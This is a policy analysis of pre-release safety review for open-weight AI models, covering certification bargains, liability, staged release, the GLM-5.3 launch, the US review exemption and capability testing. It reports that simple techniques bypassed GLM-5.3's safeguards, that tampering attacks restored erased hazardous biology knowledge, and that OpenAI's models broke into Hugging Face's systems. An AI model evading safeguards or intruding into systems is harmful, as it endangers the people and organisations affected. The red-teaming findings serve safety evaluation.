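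*Position* (2025) had already proposed requiring leading developers to release small "analog" models for outside safety research. The Manhattan plan is voluntary but calls for much stronger models, because they have to compete with Chinese ones. The models must also be safe enough to publish and must not reveal valuable company secrets. The memo describes the range of models that meet all these conditions as narrow. That range may shrink as Chinese models improve, because an American rival will need more of the abilities that make publication risky.

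The bargain would also need a rule for models that fail. If failure excused a company from publishing, one that wanted to keep its weights private would have a reason to hope for a strict evaluator, or to submit a model it expected to fail. If a company lost its safe harbour when a model failed, it would look for a lenient evaluator. Requiring a safer replacement by a fixed date would reduce both incentives.

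Companies that agree on safety thresholds can also use them against competitors. AI Central points out in *The "Safety" Cartel* that a company helping to set a threshold influences when a rival's model reaches the market. An antitrust exemption would make this easier, so it would be unwise to let the companies that benefit design the tests that open models have to pass.

### Lawsuits over misuse nobody can trace

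An antitrust safe harbour is worth the same to a developer whatever people do with its weights, but the value of Ball's protection from lawsuits depends on whether anyone could have sued successfully. Even Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which argues against prohibiting open weights, concedes that modified versions are hard to trace.

Suppose a criminal uses a modified open model to break into a hospital's computers and causes $10 million of damage. If investigators cannot tell which model the criminal used, the hospital has no case against any developer, so the liability protection is worth nothing to the developer. If they can identify the model but not the criminal, the hospital can sue only the developer. The protection could then save the developer the full $10 million, but the hospital would recover nothing.

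Ball's argument suggests that open developers would value protection from liability more than closed ones. A closed developer can always take more precautions than an open one, so a court could always find that the open developer had done too little. Ball therefore expects liability to become strict in practice for open models, so that developers would have to pay however careful they had been. This would give a wealthy company such as Meta a strong reason to seek a certificate, but a start-up with few assets would have less reason, since hardly anyone would bother to sue it.

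How fair the exchange is to the public depends on how much the certifier's standards reduce harm before release. Ball argues that lawsuits serve victims badly anyway, because only about half the money awarded reaches them, compared with an estimated 85 per cent under the federal vaccine injury compensation programme. A similar fund, paid for by certified developers, could compensate the hospital without the criminal being found. Ball does not propose such a fund, but open models strengthen the case for one. The FRONTIER Act avoids the problem by giving developers no protection from lawsuits.

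### Who pays for testing a free model?

A company that sells access to its model can recover the cost of certification from subscribers, but one that gives its weights away earns nothing from downloads, and other businesses can sell access to the same model. The Manhattan Institute memo presents competition between these hosts as a benefit because it pushes prices towards the cost of computing, but those low prices also leave the hosts little money for testing.

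The FRONTIER Act puts the cost on companies that can easily afford it, and so leaves smaller open developers untested. Ball expects philanthropies and other private funders to support certifiers generously. They might, but donors often have strong views about openness, so a certifier that depended on them would need protection from their influence as well as the industry's. The case for public funding is stronger for open models than for closed ones, because one published evaluation helps everyone who downloads the model, but no single downloader has much reason to pay for it. A small levy on the cloud companies that host open models would also spread the cost.

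### Would assessors compete by being lenient?

A developer that chooses and pays its assessor can take its business elsewhere after a bad report. The small number of customers makes this worse, because an assessor with only one or two clients could hardly afford to lose one. In a commentary on OpenAI's plan, Khan counts roughly five frontier developers and suggests that, at this scale, government assessment could be faster and more independent than a new private market.

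Ball's proposal gives developers a reason to avoid lenient certifiers. If two companies use a certifier known to be lenient and one company's model causes a major harm, the commission can revoke the certifier's licence, and both companies lose their protection from lawsuits. With open weights, however, the threat works only if investigators can trace the harm to a particular model. The commission might also hesitate to expose several leading companies to lawsuits at once. Ball calls the mechanism a blunt instrument and reserves it for serious misconduct.

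Under the FRONTIER Act, developers could not suppress a bad report, because the government would receive it at the same time as they did. The Under Secretary could also order another assessment to check the findings. An assessor could lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be poorly controlled, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. That exception would give assessors a strong reason to report problems, and perhaps to report too many.

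The bill's financial safeguards are weaker. It forbids payments that depend on the result of a separate annual audit of whether a company follows its own safety plan, but it leaves conflicts of interest among the licensed assessors to later regulations. It also makes the assessors immune from lawsuits over catastrophes, except where their wilful misconduct causes death or serious injury. This immunity has a practical reason, since few small firms could insure themselves against a billion-dollar disaster, but it leaves the threat of losing a licence as almost the only check on a careless assessor.

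Once a model's weights are open, other laboratories could also repeat the tests and expose a lenient assessor, but only after release. To address leniency earlier, the government could assign assessors at random and pay them from a levy on developers. Assessors would then have no reason to please developers, but developers would lose the freedom to leave a slow or expensive assessor, which is much of what supporters hope to gain from competition.

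## The case for widening access in stages

A single certificate for open weights reduces release to one decision, whether to keep the model private or give it to everyone. Advocates of staged release think this is the wrong decision to ask for, and that each widening of access needs its own evidence. A developer can let a few security firms use a model, then paying customers, then approved laboratories, and learn something at each step. Tse and colleagues argue that the question is often which release channel suits a model, rather than whether to release it.

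Widening access in stages could reconcile testing with openness. Defenders and researchers would get some of the benefits early, and the certifier could wait until it knew more before approving the release of the weights, the one decision it cannot reverse.

### From vetted testers to public weights

The published schemes divide the path differently, but most of what they propose fits into five stages.

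| Stage | Benefit of openness | Control the developer gives up | What a certifier would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted testers | Outside defenders can find and fix flaws in their own systems | Very little, since it knows every user | Test the model with its safeguards removed, and check how the developer chose the testers |
| Monitored service | Anyone can use the model and probe its answers | The choice of users, though it can still filter requests and close accounts | Test the whole service, including its filters, and review reports of misuse |
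| Hosted fine-tuning | Users can adapt the model to their own work | Some control over behaviour, because customers may train away refusals | Try to misuse the fine-tuning service, and inspect the provider's checks on customers |
| Vetted access to weights | Approved researchers can study the model's inner workings, and approved organisations can run it on private data | Its view of how people use the model, and any sure way of getting copies back | Approve the recipients and inspect their security |
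| Public weights | Anyone can run, study and change the model without permission | Everything except the safeguards in the weights | Decide on worst-case evidence; afterwards, issue warnings |

In hosted fine-tuning, the least familiar of these, the customer supplies the data and controls the training, but the weights stay on the provider's servers. Thinking Machines, an American AI developer, sells this service under the name Tinker. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, which the company published in July 2026, argues that hosted fine-tuning captures most of the benefits of openness. That seems to overstate the benefits, because a hospital would still have to send its records to somebody else's computers and could lose its adapted model if the provider closed the service. The company also concedes that a customer who can fine-tune a model can do more harm with it than one who can only send it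 requests.

A certifier could put an expiry date on its approval of any hosted stage and refuse to renew it if customers bypassed the filters. Approval for a laboratory to hold the weights is harder to withdraw, because one leak turns vetted access into public release. In 2023 Meta gave its first Llama model to approved researchers, and within about two weeks somebody had posted the weights on a public forum. Özcan and colleagues suggest sandboxes as a compromise, where researchers experiment with a model without receiving the raw weights. A certifier would be wise to treat any transfer of the weights as nearly irreversible if the model could cause mass harm.

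### Three designs

Özcan and colleagues would leave most models open and restrict only frontier models that exceed a safety threshold but have clear scientific value, for example by limiting downloads to credentialed researchers. Their precedents are dbGaP, an American database of genetic and health data, and UK Biobank. Researchers must apply for access to both and meet security conditions. Public safety institutes would develop the thresholds with specialists in fields such as chemical weapons, and possibly with intelligence agencies that hold classified information. A certifying body would therefore clearly fit into this design.

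In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel add that some weights might eventually go only to verified users for approved purposes. They acknowledge that adapting the rules of medical databases to AI would need careful new design. The main difficulty would be making sure that a laboratory with its own copy used the weights only for the approved purpose.

Thinking Machines leaves the decision to the developer, which would choose the most open option that the evidence supports at each step. That evidence covers outside defences as well as the model itself. Early access lets defenders patch their systems, and fine-tuning lets them build new tools. The winning team in the AI Cyber Challenge, a US defence research competition, fine-tuned a model to find and fix software flaws. With enough of this work, a model that is too risky to publish today could become safe enough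 later without changing. The company has hardly tested the idea in its own releases. It published the weights of Inkling and Inkling-Small after concluding that they were unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models, so it had little reason to keep them at an earlier stage.

The most detailed design comes from Tse and colleagues, who assess a release by four factors:

- Deployment environment: where people will run the model, and under what oversight.
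- Threat source: who or what might cause harm, from a careless user to a well-funded criminal group.
- Enabling capability: what a skilled team could make the model do after modifying it.
- Societal resilience: how well society could withstand the harm and recover.

Environment, threat source and capability determine how much danger a release creates, and resilience determines how much danger society can absorb. A release is unacceptable when it creates more danger than society can absorb. Suppose a model can find flaws in hospital software. Publishing its weights might be tolerable if hospitals usually install security updates within days, but could do great damage in a country where updates take a year.

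The factors determine whether a model is rated green, yellow or red. A developer can publish the weights of a green model, because its risk is broadly acceptable even after malicious fine-tuning. A yellow model gets a staged or restricted release, and the developer suspends the release of a red one. A model that exceeds the best closed models needs the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit, while one far behind them needs only light checks. Developers would repeat the affected tests after any material change, including a change in how they release the model, so an approval for a hosted service would not carry over to the weights.

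Staged access should apply to models in the yellow zone. The customer checks and filters that make a yellow model tolerable stop working once its weights are public, so its weights should be released only after the model has turned green. That could happen because the developer retrained it, defences improved, or better tests showed that the danger was smaller than it had seemed. Holding a model at a stage helps only if someone uses the time to work on one of these.

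### GLM-5.3 and its two-week delay

Z.AI, which co-wrote the framework with Concordia AI, had tried a staged release a few months earlier. It announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company said it would delay releasing the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety controls. At first, only selected security partners would have access, in controlled environments.

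The company had trained the model to find software flaws, but it writes in the model card, *GLM-5.3*, that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected". GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 per cent on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model turns flaws into working attacks. GLM-5.2 scored 24.4 per cent and Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 78 per cent.

Z.AI's statement promised to expand access "through a consistent and responsible process". The Standard's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* compares this plan with Project Glasswing, under which Anthropic gave an earlier Mythos model only to trusted defenders. Unlike Glasswing, Z.AI's plan was always to end with a public download of the weights. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told the newspaper that, to Wagner's knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had previously cited safety in public as a reason for delaying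 the release of weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.AI's temporary hold with OpenAI and Anthropic's requirement that organisations register before using the models that are best at hacking.

Z.AI extended access from the security partners to customers of its hosted service, and then to the public. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for Z.AI, present this sequence as an example of staged release. By the standards of their own framework, it was a limited success.

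UK AISI estimates that open models trail the best closed ones in hacking ability by four to seven months, which is roughly how long defenders with access to closed models have to prepare. The two-week delay added only about a tenth to that. Z.AI also kept a public register of software flaws found with its models. noze's *GLM-5.3*, a technical review, counted 2,436 entries on 18 August, of which 1,097 were critical or high in severity. Only 53 had been disclosed, and the details of the rest were still embargoed. Some of those flaws may already have been fixed, but security researchers commonly give software makers 90 days to repair a flaw, so many probably still had no fix when the weights came out.

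It is also unclear whether the testing could have changed the outcome. Z.AI gave an approximate release date before the tests were over. The model card lists many capability scores but no results from the safety evaluation. While the main model's weights were still on hold, the company published the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers later used Flash to build a working attack from publicly known browser flaws.

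*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the main model's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.AI and has an interest in the comparison, but the result is bad enough that Z.AI should have found the weakness during its own two weeks.

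Z.AI had also promised to reserve the most sensitive cybersecurity functions for verified users. A company can do this on its own servers, but Axios reports that Z.AI admitted it cannot control what people do with the model once the weights are public. Z.AI keeps one form of control through the licence. noze reports that any company selling access to the model must pass a Z.AI security review if its group's revenue exceeds $10 billion over twelve months. That rule would cover the largest cloud companies, which already have security teams and reputations to protect, but not the small hosts that have neither.

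A certifier could have improved on this sequence by testing the model alongside the security partners, seeing Z.AI's results, and delaying the release of the weights until the company fixed the safeguards or showed that the model's risks were acceptable without them. This would have needed more than two weeks. After GLM-5.2 was released, the US government's testing centre, CAISI, took 22 days to finish its assessment. Its assessment of GLM-5.3 came out on 17 September, after the weights were public. Only a Chinese body, or one that Z.AI had agreed to obey, could have delayed the release.

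### What counts as enough evidence?

None of the three designs specifies what evidence should move a model to the next stage. Thinking Machines lists this among its unanswered questions, along with how to treat uncertainty and how to measure whether society is ready. Tse and colleagues recommend judging all four factors together, but the factors have no common unit. A certifier working from these documents would have to make several arbitrary decisions instead of one.

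Özcan and colleagues offer a partial answer called the safety case, which UK AISI has developed for AI. The developer makes a precise claim, such as that no customer of its fine-tuning service could get useful help with a nerve agent, and sets out the evidence and the reasoning that connects it to the claim. A certifier can then challenge a particular step in the argument. This doesn't set the standard of proof, but if the certifier published its decisions, later developers could see which arguments had succeeded.

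Cybersecurity also allows simple numerical rules. A certifier might delay the public release of a model's weights until software makers had fixed 90 per cent of the critical flaws that vetted testers found. The rule would need a time limit, because some makers never fix anything. The certifier would also have to check that the testers had searched thoroughly, since a cursory search would make the target easier to reach. Even so, the rule would be better than a release date chosen in advance.

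Biological weapons are much harder to handle this way, because nobody can patch the human body. Societies can prepare by making DNA manufacturers screen their orders, which Tse and colleagues count towards resilience, but passing and enforcing such a law takes years. A model with dangerous biological skills might therefore stay at a hosted stage for a very long time. Staging would then do more to let people use the model in the meantime than to prepare the world for its release.

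Evidence from a monitored service can also mislead. Thinking Machines hopes that this stage will reveal patterns of misuse before the controls are removed. It will probably catch careless people, but a competent criminal who knows that the weights will be released has good reason to wait for them. A low number of misuse reports would therefore be weak evidence of what would happen after publication. Certifiers should rely more on tests in which experts try to use the model to do harm.

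### Stages that become permanent

Supporters of open models suspect that a temporary restriction would never end, and the designs give them some grounds for this. Thinking Machines says that its stages do not automatically lead to public weights, and Özcan and colleagues accept that future models may be too dangerous for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without them. Developers also have a reason to stop at the hosted service, because it earns them money, and they could keep describing a closed product as a step towards openness indefinitely.

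Small developers might not be able to afford to host their models. A university laboratory can upload a file for almost nothing, but a monitored service needs expensive hardware and staff to watch for abuse. Özcan and colleagues say that developers committed to openness should be prepared to invest in such systems, which is reasonable advice for Meta but doesn't help a laboratory without the money. A law that made hosting a compulsory stage would in effect keep the laboratory's model closed. Exempting models well behind the frontier, as Tse and colleagues' lighter checks suggest, would remove most of these cases, and a public or shared host could run the remaining models.

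To avoid blocking a model through inaction, a certifier could set a review date for each restricted model. On that date it would have to approve the next stage or publish a list of the evidence still missing, and the developer could appeal. This would not help if the developer preferred to keep the weights private. The Manhattan Institute's bargain avoids that problem because it includes a commitment to publish.

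Competition also makes permanent closure less likely than it appears from inside one company. In July 2025 OpenAI delayed its gpt-oss model for extra safety tests. Özcan and colleagues note that, within weeks of the model's release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published open models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations. But this competition also means that a careful developer's delay may protect the public only until a rival publishes.

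Some models should stay closed. If a model could still guide a novice through making a biological weapon despite every attempt to retrain it, refusing to publish its weights would be right, and vetted researchers could keep using it.

### Who gets access before the public?

Early access to a powerful hacking model is valuable, and whoever grants it can favour friends, customers or compatriots. Fasano and colleagues report that participants in Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, so an organisation left out of such a scheme may stay exposed for months to flaws that its better-connected competitors have already fixed. Two Chinese security firms and laboratories at two Chinese universities had submitted 86 per cent of the findings in Z.AI's register. This gives an idea of who is close to the company, although the register is not a list of GLM-5.3's launch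 partners.

Z.AI invited applications. Hugging Face's *GLM-5.3 Cybersecurity Partnership Program*, a demonstration copy of the application form, is addressed to organisations in "AI, cybersecurity, research, and technology". This description could include almost anyone and gives a rejected applicant no standard to appeal to.

Even a prominent company can be denied AI help in investigating a cyberattack. When OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing open models, safeguards prevented leading American models from helping with the investigation. Axios reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 instead. It could do so at once because the model's weights were public. Applying to a vetted-access programme might have taken days, during which an intruder could have done more damage.

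A public certifier could make vetting fairer than a company would. It could publish the criteria, hear appeals and guarantee places to organisations that many people depend on, such as hospitals and the maintainers of widely used free software. It could also offer emergency access to victims of an attack. But a government would be tempted to favour its own country's firms, and foreign defenders would have little recourse. Özcan and colleagues want safety institutes in different countries to coordinate their standards, which might extend to recognising each other's approved users.

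Some defenders can benefit without access to the model. Z.AI lets maintainers of open-source software have a GLM model scan their code for flaws, and *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) describes a similar service, OpenVuln, that the company released alongside GLM-5.3. A certifier could require the developer to pay for such a service during the vetted stage. It would reach many small projects that have nobody to fill in an application, although their volunteers would still have to find time to fix the flaws it found.

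## The case for leaving open models out of pre-release review

Each of the designs so far would let someone withhold a model's weights from the public, even if only until testing ends. Supporters of exemption oppose giving anyone that power over open models, at least until there is better evidence that the public needs it. They don't usually claim that open models are harmless. The open letter that Nvidia and more than 200 other organisations signed in July 2026 calls the risks of open weights "real and distinct", but argues that openness may reduce them more than restriction would.

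### What a review could put at risk

The letter's signatories argue on safety grounds that intruders can breach closed models, and that these models can fail in ways nobody outside the company can detect. When the weights are public, many independent researchers can look for faults. The signatories expect AI to repeat the history of open-source software, where public code has sometimes proved more secure than secret code. The comparison works better for finding faults than for fixing them. The maintainers of an open-source program can fix a flaw with a small patch, which most users will want to install. Retraining a model is slow and expensive, and anyone who prefers the faulty version can keep it. Still, a few officials working for a month could not match the scrutiny that independent researchers would give a released model, and blocking the release would prevent that scrutiny.

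The signatories also want defenders to have models as capable as the attackers'. Hugging Face's experience in July supports them, since it could use GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in without asking anyone's permission. But publication gives attackers the same model on the same day. Defenders probably gain most from models they have had time to build tools around, so delaying the newest one by a month would do them fairly little harm.

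Local control may be the strongest of the benefits. A business with its own copy of a model can keep its data on its own systems, adapt the model to its work, and keep using it whatever happens to the developer. When the US government suspended Anthropic's Fable 5 in June, customers had no copies to fall back on. An order to a developer could not have switched off a model running on a hospital's own machines. Supporters of government review before release worry that open models can't be withdrawn, but that permanence also guarantees the hospital's supply.

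The signatories have commercial interests too. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) points out that a company's source of income helps predict its position. Nvidia sells chips, so it benefits from every additional model, while OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to models that only they hold. The prediction is imperfect, because OpenAI and Google signed the letter and Anthropic did not. Signing was also fairly easy, because the letter opposes prohibition and "premature restrictions" but praises rigorous testing. A company could sign it and still accept a 30-day review.

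### The burden on small developers

A review burdens developers with more than a delay. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), models under the White House's voluntary review would stay in high-security environments for 30 days, with detailed logs of who used them and limits on access by the developer's own employees. A start-up that trains its models on rented computers might have to pay for a secure facility while its engineers are idle.

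Some research groups also publish more than finished models. EleutherAI, one of the letter's signatories, has released snapshots from throughout a model's training so that others can study how its abilities develop. Nobody could do this if each snapshot needed a review. Such models are far below the frontier and a sensible threshold would exempt them, but the White House sets its threshold through a classified process, so a small developer cannot easily plan for it.

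Exempting open models from review may help small developers less than it seems to. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports that some of them fear customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved". Companies that work with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model. An optional, publicly funded review would suit these developers better than a compulsory review or none.

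### From an open question to an executive order

In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, studied whether the government should restrict open weights. In its *Conclusion*, the agency found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule out future ones.

The first half of that finding supports exempting open models, but the agency's detailed advice supports it much less. NTIA's *Recommendations* include setting criteria for which models should be tested before their weights become widely available, and publishing the results where possible. The agency reasoned that restrictions work best before a dangerous ability first appears in an open model, because the model may be impossible to withdraw afterwards. It therefore wanted officials to measure the "policymaking runway", the time between a leading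 closed model gaining an ability and an open model matching it. It also admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of the risks.

NTIA published this under President Biden. President Trump rescinded Biden's main order on AI in January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Policy then moved towards encouraging open models. The July 2025 AI Action Plan has a section on promoting them, according to the Open Source Initiative's *White House releases AI Action Plan, includes Open Source*. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, has championed them in public.

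Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, does not distinguish between open and closed models. Under the text in the Federal Register, the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified benchmark of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may ask whether a model it is building qualifies. It may then give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to other "trusted partners", and may help choose those partners. The clause disclaiming mandatory licensing covers publishing models as well as developing them.

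This sequence fits hosted models better than open ones, because a developer that publicly posts its weights straight away has no stage at which only trusted partners use the model. The benchmark also covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that is weak at hacking but has dangerous biological knowledge would not be reviewed, whether or not its weights were public. The Congressional Research Service adds that the scheme will have gaps if major developers decline to take part or if 30 days is too short.

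The order's disclaimer is also narrow, because it limits only the section that sets up the review. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government suspended Fable 5 under its separate export control powers. Exempting open models from the review would not, by itself, stop the government from using those powers against a developer before it publishes a model.

### Whose open models did the White House exempt?

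On 4 August officials described the finished framework to companies in a private meeting, and the reports that followed seemed to contradict each other about which open models were exempt. The Wall Street Journal's *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) said the exemption covered open models made by American companies. A Bloomberg report, published in The Straits Times as *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, said it covered Chinese ones. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the policy would not apply to open models at all.

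All three reports can be right because, according to Axios, a covered frontier model has to be closed, among the most advanced available and a risk to national security. No open model can meet that definition, whatever country it comes from. The Journal's sources described the covered models as closed American ones, which suggests that closed Chinese models are outside the review too.

The exemption matters mainly for American developers, because Chinese ones were never likely to give the US government unreleased models voluntarily. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy says the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models such as Kimi K3 or Qwen. The government has other tools for those models. In 2025 it considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if the companies guaranteed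 the models' security and accepted liability for breaches, and the Commerce Department has weighed trade restrictions.

Officials may never have meant the exemption to last. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reports that officials told companies at the same meeting that they were considering adding open models. *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, mentions that an open model might face review after a breakthrough in capability. On 13 August, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) relayed a WIRED report that the White House was preparing to include open models once they reached frontier-level capabilities.

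As of early December 2026, the White House has not publicly confirmed that change, and the framework remains unpublished. According to the best available description, open models are outside the review, unless officials have amended the framework without announcing it.

Some open developers have accepted a different kind of supervision. On 29 September the heads of Meta and Nvidia, which both publish weights, signed a voluntary accord with Trump alongside those of Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Each company should have internal controls, a team that checks them, an external auditor and an independent board committee, according to CNA's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives*. The accord sets no penalties, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026), whose account of the text includes no exemption for open models. CNA reports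 that the companies met on 3 December and agreed to aim for a first board review of compliance by 31 January 2027. An auditor may therefore soon examine how Meta controls its models, even if no official tests the next one before Meta publishes it. But the accord also calls for monitoring models during deployment, which a company can hardly do after publishing the weights.

One bill in Congress, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, contains a better-reasoned exemption. It would excuse "fully open-source" models from its disclosure rules, according to LegisLetter's *H.R. 8094*. That makes sense if the developer has already published most of what the rules would require. The same reasoning wouldn't excuse an open model from a safety test, because publishing a model's code and data doesn't show whether the model can help with an attack.

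### The argument from Chinese competition

An American review binds only developers within reach of American law. If it delays their open models while Chinese companies keep publishing, customers who want open weights will use Chinese models. Americans would then face much the same risks from misuse, and their businesses would depend on models made under a rival government.

A congressional study published on 20 November 2026 found that Chinese models are already in wide use across the American economy, though much of that use is hard to track (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). The committee and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party spent seven months examining why American companies use Chinese open-weight models. They took documents and briefings from Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The committees attributed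 the use to cost, customisation, performance close to the frontier, and the lack of an American open model that could compete on price and quality.

Uren (2026), writing for Lawfare, cites some of the study's figures. In August 2026, 60 per cent of the American traffic through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different AI models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. That figure excludes companies that run a model on their own machines. Using an American model through a developer's service can cost up to 30 times as much as using a Chinese one for the same amount of text. Anysphere built its own coding model on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Airbnb told the committees that closed models offered "limited flexibility".

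The committees compare this with Huawei, whose cheap network equipment spread through rural America. Congress later paid $5 billion to help remove that equipment. The committees expect AI models to be harder to replace, because companies adapt and rename them and build them into other products. Uren finds the study vague about the security risks and thinks the greater danger is that American developers lose the market.

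None of this evidence shows that review holds American open models back. In June, Nvidia released Nemotron 3 Ultra, which scored 47.7 on an independent index of model intelligence, against 53.9 for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, according to Tom's Hardware (2026). American open models were therefore already behind when the voluntary review began in August, and exempting them from it cannot close that gap.

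A more careful version of the argument is that another delay does the most harm to an industry that is already behind. If a new open model stays competitive for six months, a 30-day review would take a sixth of that time and a 60-day review a third, which could decide whether the model was worth training. The loss would be serious, but the government could offset much of it. The committees propose a national programme that would give American open-weight developers public computing power, federal customers, lawful access to American frontier models for training, and shared facilities for evaluation. If developers could use those facilities during training, a government test before release might bring few surprises and take less time.

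Congress has also started on a smaller measure, the Open-Source AI Leadership Act (H.R. 10152). Rep. Gabe Evans (2026) announced on 1 September that a House subcommittee had passed it. The bill would have the Commerce Department support the adoption of American open models and find out what keeps people from using them. The department would also assess whether leading models from China and other adversaries have weak safeguards or could help with biological or nuclear weapons. As Evans describes the bill, though, the published comparison with American models would cover adoption, cost, capabilities and performance. A criminal could misuse an American open model as easily as a Chinese one, so it would be sensible to assess both for the same dangers.

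The exemption might also give Chinese open-source companies a boost, as Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, told Axios. The likely reason is that the best closed American models must wait 30 days for a review, while Chinese open models can be released without one. Adding American open models to the review would not remove that advantage, since Chinese developers would still be outside it. Only restrictions on the use of Chinese models could, and the committees favour such restrictions. According to Yeni Safak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, they want to extend an existing ban on DeepSeek in civilian agencies to all Chinese-developed models in federal systems and contract work, and to remove such models from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Cursor has told the committees that it will explore phasing out Chinese models,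 as Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports.

Such bans reduce dependence but do very little to prevent misuse. In late September and early October, an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. Neither American procurement rules nor an American review of American models could have prevented that attack. This is the best evidence in the study for exempting open models from review, although the committees do not present it that way.

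### Rewarding the models that are hardest to correct

Under the August definition, a developer can exempt a powerful new model from review by publishing its weights. The government therefore doesn't ask to test open models, even though they, unlike closed models, can't be withdrawn after release.

This incentive is weak for now. The review is voluntary, and a company would usually lose far more money by giving away its best model than by waiting a month. The incentive could still influence a developer such as Meta, which publishes some models and keeps others closed, especially since industry executives told the Journal that skipping the review would be risky. It would be much stronger if Congress made the review compulsory and kept the exemption. A company that expected its model to fail could then release it lawfully only by publishing the weights, so the most dangerous models would be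 the most likely to be released that way.

Most of the benefits of openness would also survive a short delay. Outside scrutiny, local control and price competition would begin a month later and last as long as people kept copies of the model, as would any undetected defect. Supporters of exemption can fairly answer that reviews tend to grow, and that a voluntary one-month review might become compulsory and take a year. A deadline fixed in law would guard against that while still letting testers see the model before release.

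A narrower exemption would keep most of what its supporters want. An American open model could skip the review if it was no more dangerous than models anyone can already download, because stopping it would mainly send users to a Chinese alternative. Testers would examine only models that would put a dangerous ability into open weights for the first time, which is when NTIA thought restrictions could do the most good. The change WIRED reported in August comes close to this, but its threshold of "frontier-level" capability would be too high. The House Homeland Security Committee notes that GLM-5.3, the newest model from Z.AI (formerly Zhipu), can build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model that was too dangerous for general release only five months earlier. People can strip GLM-5.3's safeguards for a few thousand dollars of computing. Yet it was still well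 behind the best closed model on the ExploitBench hacking test, so an equally capable American open model might have escaped review because it was not at the frontier. Reviewers should compare a new open model with the best one already available for download.

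## Can testers find out what a modified model could do?

To compare a new open model with the best one already available for download, reviewers need to know what each could do after someone modifies it. Most published safety tests instead measure how a model behaves in the form its developer plans to release.

Capability tests can get much closer to the answer, though they can't prove that a model lacks a dangerous ability. A certifier would run them in roughly this order:

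1. Define the harm and the people who might cause it.
2. Test the model as released.
3. Test a helpful-only variant, meaning a version trained to comply with requests the model would normally refuse.
4. Test the model after further training in the dangerous field.
5. Add tools, such as a web browser, and allow repeated attempts.
6. Compare the scores with those of human experts and other models.

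Testing the modified versions costs far more than testing the released one, so a certifier needs to know how much it adds.

### Why prompting gives only a lower bound

The simplest test for a dangerous ability is to ask the model to use it. A correct answer shows that the model has the ability, but a wrong answer or a refusal shows much less, because better wording or further training might have produced the right answer. Testers can't try every wording, because there are more possible prompts of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) than particles in the known universe. The most dangerous answer testers get is therefore only a lower bound on what the model could do.

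Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, measured how misleading that bound can be. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that scored 70 per cent on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, and used eight methods to try to remove its knowledge of the subject. They saved eight versions from each method and added one model from earlier research, for a total of 65. They then attacked the models in 11 ways, five that changed only the prompt and six that tampered with the model itself.

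The version with the best balance of forgetting and general usefulness scored 26 per cent, about what random guessing would achieve. The best prompting attack raised its score to 28 per cent, so a certifier who used only prompts would have concluded that the knowledge was gone. After the best tampering attack, it scored 66 per cent, close to the model's original score.

For 64 of the 65 models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompting attack. Researchers from UK AISI also tried their own prompting attacks, which the rest of the team had not seen. Fine-tuning equalled or beat those on 60 models.

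On five models, though, a good prompt got more out of the model than fine-tuning did, so certifiers can't treat the result of a tampering test as the most a model could do. The original Llama model also scored higher with the best prompt (75 per cent) than with the best tampering (71 per cent). Tampering tests raise the lower bound on what a model can do, often by a lot, but somebody with a new method could raise it again.

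These figures come from one small model and a multiple-choice test, so they may not carry over to a frontier model. Still, three underlying patterns accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in how well the 11 attacks worked, which suggests that a certifier with little time could learn nearly as much from a few well-chosen attacks as from a long list.

### Deciding who the attacker is

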